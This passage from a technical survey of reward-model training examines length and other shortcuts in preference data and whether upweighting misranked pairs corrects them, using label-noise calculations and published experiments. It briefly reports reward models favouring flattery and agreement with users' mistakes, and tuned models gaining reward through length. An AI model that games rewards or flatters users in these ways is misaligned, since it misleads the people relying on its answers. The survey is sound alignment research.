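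A stricter cut-off, such as a margin below −1, excludes these near-ties. It also concentrates the error set on pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the label, and bad labels may be common among them. The cut-off has to suit the model, because margins usually grow during training. A margin of −1 could be rare halfway through the first epoch but common at the end.

Weights can take more than two values. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies learned weights to reward models, on the grounds that preference data is noisy and comes from many places. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how extra weight on each of 74,508 training pairs would change a reward model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. They then solved for the weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained.

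About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy pairs, while overall accuracy barely changed. The method closely resembles the two-stage scheme, but it selects pairs by their estimated effect on a benchmark rather than by the first model's mistakes, so it may downweight some misranked pairs or even reverse their labels.

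### Repeating pairs or multiplying the loss

JTT repeats each example in the error set λ times. Multiplying the example's loss by λ instead gives mathematically the same objective, but the training runs differ. With the multiplier, the final model is trained on each pair once per epoch and takes a larger step on the misranked ones. Repetition with λ = 5 trains it on each misranked pair five times per epoch, and if a quarter of the pairs are misranked, it also doubles the size of the dataset.

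Reward model developers often avoid repeated passes over the data because of overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that their results were much more sensitive to the number of epochs than to the learning rate, which they could change by up to 50% with little effect. *Command A* describes reward models that memorise their data and collapse on a second epoch. Verhoeven and colleagues also got their best validation results after one epoch. Their training loss dropped sharply with each new pass, which suggests that the models had memorised pairs from earlier passes.

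*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) offers a theoretical reason for stopping early. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of options that all start with the same score. After one step of training, the difference between two options' scores is proportional to the difference in their wins minus losses. An option with 60 wins and 40 losses moves up 20 units, and an option with one win and no losses moves up one. With unlimited training, the undefeated option's score would keep rising because it has no losses to offset its win. Repeating that win five times moves the option up five units from a single judgment. A multiplier of 5 has the same effect in this calculation, so although it avoids repeated exposure, it still puts more trust in one label.

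A second epoch is not always harmful. Singhal and colleagues found no significant drop in evaluation accuracy even after five epochs. The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) also trained its own reward models, and eight of the best eighteen were trained for two epochs.

Repeating only the misranked pairs may lead the model to memorise them, so that it ranks them correctly without relying any less on length. Verhoeven and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their models memorised exceptions to the length rule but still applied the rule to new pairs. Developers can avoid repetition by keeping every misranked pair and sampling one in five of the others. If a quarter of the pairs are misranked, this discards 60% of the data.

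### What other corrections assume

Two-stage upweighting requires information about the shortcut only for validation. Training relies on the assumption that the first model's errors come largely from the shortcut. Other methods use more explicit information.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, assume that developers can name and measure each shortcut. Their method, PRISM, penalises correlation between the reward and the measured features, and requires a slightly larger margin when two responses have similar features. They measure length by counting characters and sycophancy by having GPT-4o rate responses. GPT-4o also rates helpfulness, which a reward model should track, so a list of measured features can easily include something that isn't a shortcut.

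*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats each response as the product of hidden factors, some tied to the shortcut and some independent of it, and trains the reward model only on the independent ones. Finding these normally requires a measurement that stands in for the shortcut, such as response length. In theory, the method also works without one if several people label the data, all of them rely on every factor that matters, and no irrelevant factor influences all of them. Without a stand-in measurement, the method therefore cannot separate length from quality if every labeller favours longer answers.

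## What should the error set contain, by calculation?

Suppose the label favours the longer response in 60% of 100,000 preference pairs, which is close to the share in Stack and in Anthropic's data. Suppose also that every pair has one better response, and that annotators picked the worse one at random in a fraction η of the pairs, regardless of length. The 60% share and η determine how many of the shorter responses that annotators preferred are actually better.

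If the longer response is truly better in a fraction *q* of the pairs, the labels favour it in *q*(1 − η) + (1 − *q*)η of them. Setting this to 0.60 gives

*q* = (0.60 − η) / (1 − 2η)

The 63% agreement between judges implies an error rate of η = 0.25, which gives *q* = 0.70. Random errors pull the recorded share towards 50%, so length predicts quality better than the labels suggest.

| | Label favours the longer response | Label favours the shorter response |
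|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better (70,000) | 52,500 sound | 17,500 mislabelled |
| Shorter response is better (30,000) | 7,500 mislabelled | 22,500 sound |

An identification model that ranks pairs by length alone misranks every pair in the right-hand column. Its error set has 40,000 pairs, of which 22,500 are correctly labelled and 17,500 are mislabelled. So even a model that learns only the shortcut produces an error set with 44% bad labels. With η = 0.10, the longer response is better in 62.5% of pairs, and the error set still has 40,000 pairs, but 33,750 are correctly labelled and 6,250 are mislabelled.

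### A better first model gives a worse error set

A perfect identification model would misrank only the mislabelled pairs, which number 25,000 when η = 0.25. Real reward models fall between these extremes. For example, a model that ranks a random half of the pairs by content and the rest by length misranks 12,500 pairs in the first half and 20,000 in the second. Of these 32,500 misranked pairs, 11,250 are correctly labelled.

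| Identification model (η = 0.25) | Picks the better response | Size of error set | Sound pairs in it | Short preferred answers in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 70% | 40,000 | 56% | 100% |
| Content on half, length on half | 85% | 32,500 | 35% | 88% |
| Perfect | 100% | 25,000 | 0% | 70% |

The last column shows that the share of short preferred answers in an error set is weak evidence about whether the labels are correct. In the perfect model's error set, 70% of the pairs have a short preferred answer, although every label is wrong and the model doesn't use length at all. This happens because the longer response is better in most pairs, so most random label errors mark the shorter response as preferred.

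*JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preference judgments with rubric scoring, is close to an extreme case. It uses outputs generated at several levels of quality, and the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Human judges picked that output in only 66.9%. A length-only model would therefore misrank about a third of the comparisons against the human labels. If the designed quality levels are correct, nearly all of these counterexamples are judges' errors. But the judges may have had good reasons to prefer a shorter output, in which case the designed levels are wrong rather than the labels.

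The pattern in the table follows a simple rule. Let *t* be the fraction of pairs on which the identification model prefers the worse response. A pair enters the error set if the model is wrong and the label right, or the reverse, so

sound pairs : mislabelled pairs = *t*(1 − η) : (1 − *t*)η

Most of the error set is sound only if the model's error rate, *t*, is higher than the labels' error rate, η. Nobody can observe either rate directly, but agreement rates offer a rough test. If the model agrees with new labels less often than two annotators agree with each other, it is less accurate than an annotator and its error set should be mostly sound. If it agrees more often, the error set should be mostly mislabelled.

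The answer depends heavily on the label error rate η. Singhal and colleagues report an evaluation accuracy of 70% for a reward model trained on Stack, so a cross-fitted model of similar quality would misrank about 30,000 of the 100,000 pairs. Of those, 7,500 would be correctly labeled if η is 0.25, and 22,500 if η is 0.10. Mislabeled pairs become the majority when η exceeds about 0.18, and published agreement figures imply values from about 0.11 to 0.25, so the number of misranked pairs alone is not enough to tell whether most of them are mislabeled.

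The same problem occurs when training classifiers. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari et al., 2024) explains why making the first model robust to bad labels doesn't fix a two-stage method. A robust model correctly predicts a different label for the mislabelled examples, so they fill the error set. The damage is greater if a method favours the worst errors. SELF, which retrains a network's last layer on the misclassified examples with the highest loss, reached 92.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with clean labels and 7.6% with 10% label noise. RAD, which upweights all the errors, fell from 91.2% to 79.3%. Weighting by known groups lost little accuracy (91.6% to 90.9%), because those weights don't depend on whether a model's prediction matches the label.

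*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) proves a version of this result for a linear classifier with many informative features. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the share of wrong labels among the fraction θ of examples with the highest error is at least about η/θ, or nearly 100% if θ is no larger than η. With η = 0.25, the quarter of examples with the highest error would be almost entirely mislabelled, as in the bottom row of the table above.

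### Enrichment has a ceiling

Liu and colleagues judged their error sets by enrichment, which is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. A group can't make up more than 100% of the error set, so its enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by its share of the data. Short preferred answers make up 40% of the data, so their ceiling is 2.5. For waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of their dataset, the ceiling is about 85, well above the 15.9 that JTT achieved.

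An enrichment of 2 would thus be unimpressive for a rare group but close to the maximum for short preferred answers. Even then, it would be weak evidence that the scheme had found sound counterexamples, because the perfect model's error set has an enrichment of 1.75 (70% divided by 40%) and contains no sound pairs. The half-and-half model's error set has an enrichment of 2.2. The useful range is 1.75 to 2.5, though its lower end depends on η and would be about 1.6 at η = 0.10.

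### What λ does to the final model

Consider many pairs of one kind, similar enough that the final model treats them alike. Annotators record the better response as preferred with probability *p*, which is 1 − η in the example. Suppose the identification model ranks these pairs correctly. Labels that favour the better response then get a weight of 1, and labels that favour the worse one get a weight of λ. If the final model gives the better response a probability *s* of winning, its expected loss is

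−*p* log *s* − λ(1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*)

This is lowest when *s* = *p* / (*p* + λ(1 − *p*)). The log-odds of *s*, which in the Bradley-Terry model are the same as the margin between the better response and the worse one, are then

log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log λ

Upweighting lowers the margin by log λ, and the ranking reverses once λ exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). If the identification model ranks these pairs wrongly, λ multiplies the other term of the loss, and the margin rises by log λ instead.

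| λ (*p* = 0.75) | Final margin where the first model was right | Final margin where the first model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.10 | +1.10 |
| 2 | +0.41 | +1.79 |
| 3 | 0 | +2.20 |
| 5 | −0.51 | +2.71 |

Ordinary training, shown in the first row, already ranks both kinds of pair correctly. If the final model is flexible enough to learn the right probability for every kind of pair, it has no misrankings for the scheme to fix. Upweighting changes the size of that model's margins and, beyond the limit, makes its rankings worse.

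Above the limit, the final model contradicts the identification model everywhere, so its accuracy equals the identification model's error rate. With λ = 5 and an identification model that uses only length, the final model always prefers the shorter response and is 30% accurate. If the identification model is perfect, the final model is always wrong. In effect, the scheme penalises whatever the identification model relied on, whether that was length or quality.

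Oh and colleagues' experiments show such reversals in image classifiers. They flipped labels at random and ran JTT with the error set added 50 times, far above the limit for any noise level they tried. The table gives average accuracy on the test images.

| Labels flipped | Limit on λ | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, JTT | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
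| 0% | none | 96.9% | 86.5% | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 94.5% | 67.0% | 92.7% | 81.0% |
| 20% | 4 | 91.3% | 13.5% | 89.1% | 35.7% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 85.8% | 25.8% |

Both tasks have two classes, so guessing would give about 50%. A model with 13.5% accuracy has learned to tell the birds apart but mostly swaps their labels. The formula also predicts a reversal at 10% noise, but accuracy only dropped. Regularisation probably kept the final model from reversing. On Waterbirds, the first model trained for 50 epochs and may also have memorised some of the flipped labels, which would have kept them out of the error set. The CelebA result at 20% noise had a standard deviation of 29 points across runs, so some runs may have reversed while others did not.

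A toy dataset in the same paper has 1,000 points that the shortcut classifies correctly and five that it misclassifies, with random labels on about 20% of the points. JTT's final model fit the five points rather than the thousand, as the formula predicts when the first model has learned only the shortcut.

### How large λ can be

By the earlier calculation, 72.6% agreement between judges implies *p* ≈ 0.84, which puts the limit on λ at about 5. Agreement of 63% implies *p* ≈ 0.755 and a limit of about 3. The second limit may be too high, because it assumes that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers were equally accurate. If the researchers had always been right, the crowd workers' accuracy would be 63% and the limit would be 1.7.

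Read the other way, a given λ is safe only if more than λ/(1 + λ) of the labels are correct.

| λ | Where Liu and colleagues used it | Label accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Waterbirds | 99.0% |
| 50 | CelebA | 98.0% |
| 6 | MultiNLI and CivilComments | 85.7% |
| 4 | Smallest value tried on text | 80.0% |

Labels for bird species and hair colour can plausibly meet the requirements in the first two rows. Preference labels that are 84% accurate fall just short of the third row's requirement, and labels that are 75.5% accurate also miss the fourth. On text, Liu and colleagues tried only upweighting factors of 4, 5 and 6, and 6 worked best on both datasets, so their results don't show that smaller factors would have worked.

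A single limit also hides differences between pairs. Annotators would agree 72.6% of the time whether they were 84% accurate on every pair or 95% accurate on half of the pairs and 65% accurate on the other half. In the second case, the limit is 19 for the easy half and 1.9 for the hard half. With λ = 3, the final model would keep the first model's correct rankings on the easy pairs but reverse them on the hard pairs. If annotators are evenly split on a pair, any λ above 1 creates a preference where there should be none.

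### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that labelling errors occur at random, that cross-fitting keeps each label from influencing the model used to check it, and that the final model is flexible and has plenty of data. None of these assumptions holds exactly for preference data.

Labelling errors are unlikely to be random. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried standard methods for learning from noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preference modelling, because such methods typically assume that errors don't depend on the example. The direction of the errors strongly affects how much of the length-only model's error set is correctly labelled. With 25,000 pairs still mislabelled and 60% of labels still favouring the longer response, annotators might err only by choosing padded answers over better short ones. All the errors would then be in pairs labelled in favour of the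 longer response, and every pair in the error set would be correctly labelled. If annotators instead err only by rejecting long answers that are better, all the errors are in pairs labelled in favour of the shorter response, and just 37.5% of the same error set is correctly labelled. Counting labels by length can't distinguish the two cases, because the 60% share is the same in both.

Errors probably also cluster on nearly tied pairs. That lowers the limit on λ for those pairs and raises it for the rest, so the rankings that matter least would reverse first.

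Without cross-fitting, memorised pairs drop out of the error set. If the identification model memorises a random half of the labels it would otherwise contradict, that half gets a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of λ, so a λ of 5 acts like a λ of 3. Memorisation makes a large λ less dangerous, but only by weakening the scheme. However, Verhoeven and colleagues' results show that real reward models don't memorise at random.

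The length-only model is a simplification too. Zhao and colleagues found that a reward model's scores rise steadily with length among short responses but level off among longer ones, and sometimes dip slightly. A real model therefore has a weaker length bias when both responses are long, so its error set will miss some pairs in which the shorter one was preferred.

The final model may be less flexible than the calculation assumes, and the scheme is most promising in that case. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line has to miss some of the points, and weights influence which ones. Similarly, a reward model that can't judge content well has to misrank some pairs, and ordinary training leads it to rely on length in a way that suits the majority. Extra weight on sound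 counterexamples can change which pairs it misranks, but mislabelled pairs in the error set have just as much influence.

A final model can also be so flexible that it fits every individual label instead of the average for each kind of pair. The weights then matter less as training continues. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on one class up to 256 times those on the other. The weights affected predictions early on but made no clear difference after enough epochs. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases.

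L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the finding on the same image collection, but L2 regularisation didn't help there when one class was rarer than the other.

Reward model training usually stops well before that point. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains that early stopping and strong regularisation keep a network from fitting all its training labels, so the weights continue to have a significant effect, though not necessarily one that improves predictions on new data. λ should therefore keep much of its effect after a single epoch, which makes the limits of 3 to 5 a more realistic guide than the hope that the effect of a large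 λ will fade with further training.

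## Are misranked pairs mostly cases where a shorter answer was preferred?

The best evidence indicates that the shorter response was preferred in most of the pairs that a reward model gets most confidently wrong. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-7B for five epochs on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and tracked the margin of every training pair. They left out the first epoch as too noisy and averaged the margins from the other four. They then grouped pairs with similar averages and calculated how often the longer response was preferred in each group.

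The proportion of pairs in which the longer response was preferred rose steadily with the average margin. In the large majority of pairs with strongly negative margins, the shorter response was preferred, but the model favored length and scored the longer one higher. The pattern was clearest in WebGPT.

However, this finding describes only the confident errors, because most pairs had average margins close to zero. *Less is More* (2025) reports that margins from newer models also cluster around zero on three preference datasets, including Anthropic's. It attributes this to ambiguous labels, but a model that can't judge the content would produce the same cluster. In the same experiments, a reward model's margins barely correlated with margins derived from a lightly tuned language model's response probabilities, so which pairs count as misranked depends heavily on the model that scores them.

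### How much the models relied on length

Singhal and colleagues tuned language models using separate reward models, usually trained for only one or two epochs. The average score rose, largely because outputs got longer. Among outputs of similar length, the improvement was only 2% of the total rise on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also tried a formula that rewarded only length. On WebGPT, automated judges preferred the resulting outputs to the untuned model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the real reward model. The judges may themselves favour length, which would inflate both percentages.

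Other data can produce the opposite bias, toward shorter responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that scores rose with length for a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data together. But when Singhal and colleagues used only the harmlessness comparisons, the correlation between score and length was about −0.3, perhaps because a refusal is usually both short and harmless. Such a model's confident errors should mostly be pairs in which the longer response was preferred.

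They also tried three changes to the training data, two of which resemble the two-stage scheme:

- Length balancing drops pairs in which the longer response won until long and short winners are equally common at every size of length difference. On Stack, giving short winners a weight of about 1.5 would have a similar effect.
- Low-confidence training uses a first model's average margins, as the two-stage scheme does, but drops about half of the pairs instead of reweighting them.
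- Random pairing adds 25% more pairs, in which a response to the prompt beats a response to some other prompt.

The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs. The figure in parentheses is the correlation between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5% (0.72) | 70.0% (0.55) | 80.0% (0.67) |
| Length balancing | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
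| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |
| Random pairing added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80.0% (0.43) |

Low-confidence training cut the length correlation on Stack from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy fell from 70% to 59.5%, about what always choosing the longer response would achieve. This result is not a clean test of misranked pairs, because the published thresholds don't make clear whether the retained half included the strongly negative pairs.

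Length balancing removed the correlation on Stack but lowered accuracy by eight points. On RLCD, it lowered accuracy by seven points and left the correlation almost unchanged. Unequal numbers of long and short winners can't be the main cause of the length bias on RLCD, so giving short winners more weight may not fix it either.

Lower accuracy doesn't always mean a worse reward model, since the held-out labels also favour longer responses. On Stack, the language model tuned with the balanced reward model wrote answers 42% shorter than the one tuned with the ordinary reward model, and the automated judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. In the same comparison on RLCD, the judges preferred the balanced model's answers 44% of the time. With low-confidence training, they preferred the resulting answers 44% of the time on both WebGPT and Stack, and the comparison on RLCD was a tie.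 Only random pairing, which doesn't use misranked pairs, reduced the length correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy.

### Counting the errors on new pairs

No published study seems to sort a reward model's training errors by shortcut. The nearest equivalent comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained ordinary reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and reported accuracy on 5,000 held-out pairs, split by which response was longer. The longer response was the recorded choice in 58% of the test pairs, a figure used to calculate the last column below.

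The two bottom rows are also calculations. They assume a hypothetical model that always picks the better response and ignores length, tested against labels with random errors.

| Model | Accuracy, longer response chosen | Accuracy, shorter response chosen | Share of errors where the shorter response was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 56.9% | 62% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66% |
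| Perfect model, 25% of labels wrong | 85.3% | 60.7% | 66% |
| Perfect model, 10% of labels wrong | 93.1% | 85.7% | 60% |

Pairs where the shorter answer was preferred make up nearly two thirds of the real models' errors, compared with 42% of all test pairs. But they make up about the same share of the perfect model's errors, so this figure isn't evidence of a length bias.

The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pair is more informative, but only if the label error rate is known. Agreement between judges of Anthropic's data implies an error rate of 25%. At that rate, the perfect model's gap is 25 points, slightly wider than Qwen's 24. Gemma's gap of 33 points is harder to explain without a length bias. If only 10% of labels are wrong, the perfect model's gap shrinks to seven points, and both real models look strongly biased.

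After Zhao and colleagues corrected for length, Qwen's accuracy rose to 65.7% on pairs where the shorter response was chosen and fell to 73.6% on pairs where the longer one was. Per thousand test pairs, it ranked about 37 more of the shorter-chosen pairs correctly and 41 fewer of the longer-chosen pairs, so its overall agreement with the labels hardly changed.

The corrected model nevertheless selected better responses. When each reward model picked the best of eight outputs, GPT-4 preferred the picks to a fixed set of reference answers 76.4% of the time after the correction, compared with 73.8% before. The corrected model's picks were also about 15% shorter. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, this is reasonable evidence that the original model overvalued length, and that at least some of the misranked pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred were probably labelled correctly.

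More balanced accuracy would not have been enough to show this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from one that goes too far or shifts the model's reliance to another feature. In the paper's experiment, a length penalty shortened a language model's answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions.

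### Beyond length

A reward model can also make confident errors that can't be found by counting words. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures the effect of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features by rewriting responses to strengthen one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

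On average, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the votes. If each voter is right 75% of the time and voters err independently, the majority is wrong on about 16% of pairs.

Disagreement between models and people also varied by feature, from only about 15% for list formatting, which people preferred and models scored higher, to above 50% for jargon and vagueness. A pair in which people preferred a plain, specific answer to a vague one of equal length could therefore easily end up in the error set, and neither balancing by length nor a length-only identification model would detect it.

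The reward models scored the flattering version higher only slightly less often than people preferred it, but they ranked 40.6% of those pairs differently from the human majority. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models to disfavour flattery, that figure rose to 44.4%.

Reward models can also use agreement with the user as a shortcut, and the resulting errors are clearer than those based on length. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), public reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with a user's mistake than to responses that corrected it.

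### Newer models can penalise length

The length bias has also changed direction in some recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five models compare a correct and an incorrect answer to grade-school maths problems. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, and the correct ones came in a concise version averaging 171 words and a verbose version averaging 477. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer.

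| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model could distinguish correct from incorrect answers only when the correct one was longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. If one of the newer models served as the identification model, its error set could contain many correctly labelled pairs in which the *longer* response was preferred. Upweighting them would push the final model back towards preferring longer responses, which may be the right correction.

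On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, the correlation between response length and score was 0.61 for the oldest of the same five models and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer ones, even though the newer models penalised verbosity in the maths test. Longer responses probably score higher partly because they are often better, so a correlation between length and score is weak evidence of a length bias.

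Length may also matter less when every response is long. *PIKA* (2025) examined reward model choices among five candidates of about 1,300 tokens each. The reward model chose the longest candidate on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. This fits the levelling-off that Zhao and colleagues found from about 100 tokens.

### Did the short winners deserve to win?

Singhal and colleagues took the recorded labels as correct and didn't ask anyone to judge the confidently misranked pairs again. Their result shows that the model's ranking agreed with length rather than the label, but not that the model was wrong or that length caused its ranking.

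They acknowledge that length can be a legitimate sign of an informative answer, and one of their examples illustrates this. A WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before tuning, the language model replied only "paper cups and plastic cups". After tuning, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options at length, with some muddled physics. If an annotator had mistakenly picked the short reply, a reward model that preferred the long one would have a negative margin on the pair. In the binned data, this pair would look the same as one where the reward model was misled by length.

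A label that prefers the shorter answer is easier to trust if labelling errors come mainly from people overrating length. *JudgmentBench* offers some evidence that they do. The output designed to be better was nearly always the longer one, so in a follow-up the researchers regenerated the weaker outputs to be longer than the better ones and asked returning judges to compare them again. By their estimate, about two thirds of the better output's original advantage was associated with length. They caution that this isn't all bias, since longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a target length may have changed the quality.

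Human raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment favoured the five features less than the reward model did. Feature strength had an average correlation of −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the reward model's. Raters who dislike padding may still favour a longer answer for its content, and they can still misclick or miss a factual error. Some of their mistakes would then be pairs where they chose the shorter answer. A reward model that ranked those pairs correctly would disagree with the labels, so the pairs would enter the error set alongside the sound counterexamples.

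## Are misranked pairs mostly wrong, disputed or too difficult?

In Anthropic's data, the pairs that reward models misrank most confidently seem to be mostly mislabelled or disputed. Pairs misranked by a smaller margin probably include more correct labels, and some pairs are too hard for the model. The strongest evidence of bad labels comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, whose ten reward models gave about 25% of the training pairs a negative average margin. They compared these margins with GPT-4's labels, then trained new models on pairs from different margin ranges.

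### What GPT-4 thought of the labels

For the comparison with GPT-4, the researchers used pairs that none of the ten models had trained on. They sorted these pairs by average margin, divided them into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 which response in each pair was better.

| Group of 500 held-out pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the recorded label |
|---|---|
| Lowest margins | 16.4% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
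| Highest margins | 95.6% |

The held-out set had about 17,000 pairs, so the first row covers only the 3% with the lowest margins. Many more pairs were misranked, and GPT-4's agreement with the labels on the rest of them should fall between 16% and 54%. If agreement rises steadily with the margin, it averages about 35%, so GPT-4 rejects roughly two thirds of the labels on misranked pairs.

GPT-4 is a useful check only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the reward models. Suppose it picks the better response with probability *a*, whether or not the label is right. Even if every label in a group were wrong, GPT-4 would agree with a fraction 1 − *a* of them. Agreement of 16.4% therefore means that either GPT-4 is right on at least 83.6% of these pairs, or its mistakes tend to coincide with the reward models'.

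High accuracy is plausible because pairs with extreme margins may be easy to judge. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared finished chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 91% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 93%.

The judge and the reward model could also plausibly share mistakes. Singhal and colleagues found that the shorter response was the recorded choice in the large majority of confident errors. If the same were true of 84% of the pairs here, a judge that always picked the longer response, without reading either, would agree with 16% of the labels. The prompt for comparing chatbots told GPT-4 to ignore length, but such an instruction may not remove a preference for longer responses.

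The paper's example of an incorrect preference, the pair about studying for a test, shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." The rejected response gives nearly a hundred words of sensible but generic advice about splitting up the material and avoiding distractions.

The label is almost certainly wrong, but a model that scored only length would misrank the pair too. Upweighting the pair would teach the final model to prefer a short response that doesn't answer the question.

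### Training on the lowest-ranked pairs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divided the training pairs into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the remaining tenths did much better. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, accuracy improved.

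This result is weaker evidence of bad labels than it looks, because the way they selected the pairs could produce it even if every original label were correct. Suppose the original models had always ranked the longer response higher. The shorter response would then be the recorded choice in every misranked pair, so a new model trained on those pairs would learn to prefer short responses. In Anthropic's data the longer response is preferred about 58% of the time, so the new model would be about 42% accurate. With the labels flipped, it would learn to prefer long responses and be about 58% accurate.

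The model trained on the highest tenth soon reached a training loss near zero, but it was not the most accurate on the validation set. The researchers conclude that it had learned surface patterns. A model's confident disagreement with a label may also come from such patterns.

Their tests on the full dataset are more informative. Models trained with flipped or softened labels on the suspect pairs scored lower than the ordinary model on the original validation labels, but their scores were steadier on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed.

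The team then used the reward models to tune chatbots. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, GPT-4 clearly preferred the chatbots tuned with the corrected reward models, but their advantage was smaller on ordinary requests. A good reply to a harmful prompt is often a short refusal, so a bias toward longer replies shared by GPT-4 and the reward models is less likely to explain the result on those prompts. This is modest evidence that many of the suspect labels were wrong.

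### Flipping every misranked label

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) went further and reversed the label on every pair misranked by a reward model trained on the human labels. These pairs made up 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries.

To check the result, they tuned language models on both versions of each dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often a judge preferred a model's output after DPO to its output before DPO.

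| Labels | Anthropic's data | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Misranked pairs flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was instructed to favour concise answers, so a bias towards long answers probably doesn't explain the improvement. Xu and colleagues conclude that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled, which would mean more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. The result on Anthropic's data supports this. On TL;DR, the improvement is about the size of the sampling error for 4,000 test prompts, so correct and incorrect flips may have nearly cancelled out.

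Flipping can also help by making the labels more consistent with each other. A language model may learn more from consistent labels even if some of them are wrong.

Xu and colleagues used the flipped labels as the ground truth in all their other experiments. Their best reward model reached 91.8% accuracy on Anthropic's data by this standard, far above the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. But they had flipped the labels to match one reward model's rankings, which makes the labels easier for another reward model to predict.

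They give two reasons why a pair might have a low or negative margin. The model may detect no strong feature in the pair, or the pair's features may conflict with stronger ones that the model learned elsewhere. The second reason applies equally to mislabelled pairs and to correctly labelled pairs that contradict the length shortcut.

### Pairs beyond the model's ability

Even a correctly labelled pair can harm training. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used cross-fitting to measure how difficult preference pairs are. They tuned models with DPO on halves of the data and averaged each pair's held-out loss over three splits.

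DPO has no separate reward model, but it implicitly scores each response based on how much more likely the tuned model is to write it than the original model was. As with a reward model, the loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores, and a high loss means a negative margin.

The difficulty of pairs was fairly stable. Four models learned 300 held-out pairs in much the same order across 40 runs with different training samples. Leaving out the hardest pairs helped all four models in the main experiment. On UltraFeedback, a large and widely used preference dataset, including the harder half lowered the models' win rate by 9.4%.

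If the hard pairs were mostly mislabelled, flipping their labels should have helped. Gao and colleagues tried this on a smaller, curated dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% and tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but its performance didn't recover. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs in with the hard ones didn't help either. They suggest instead that the hard pairs were beyond the model's ability.

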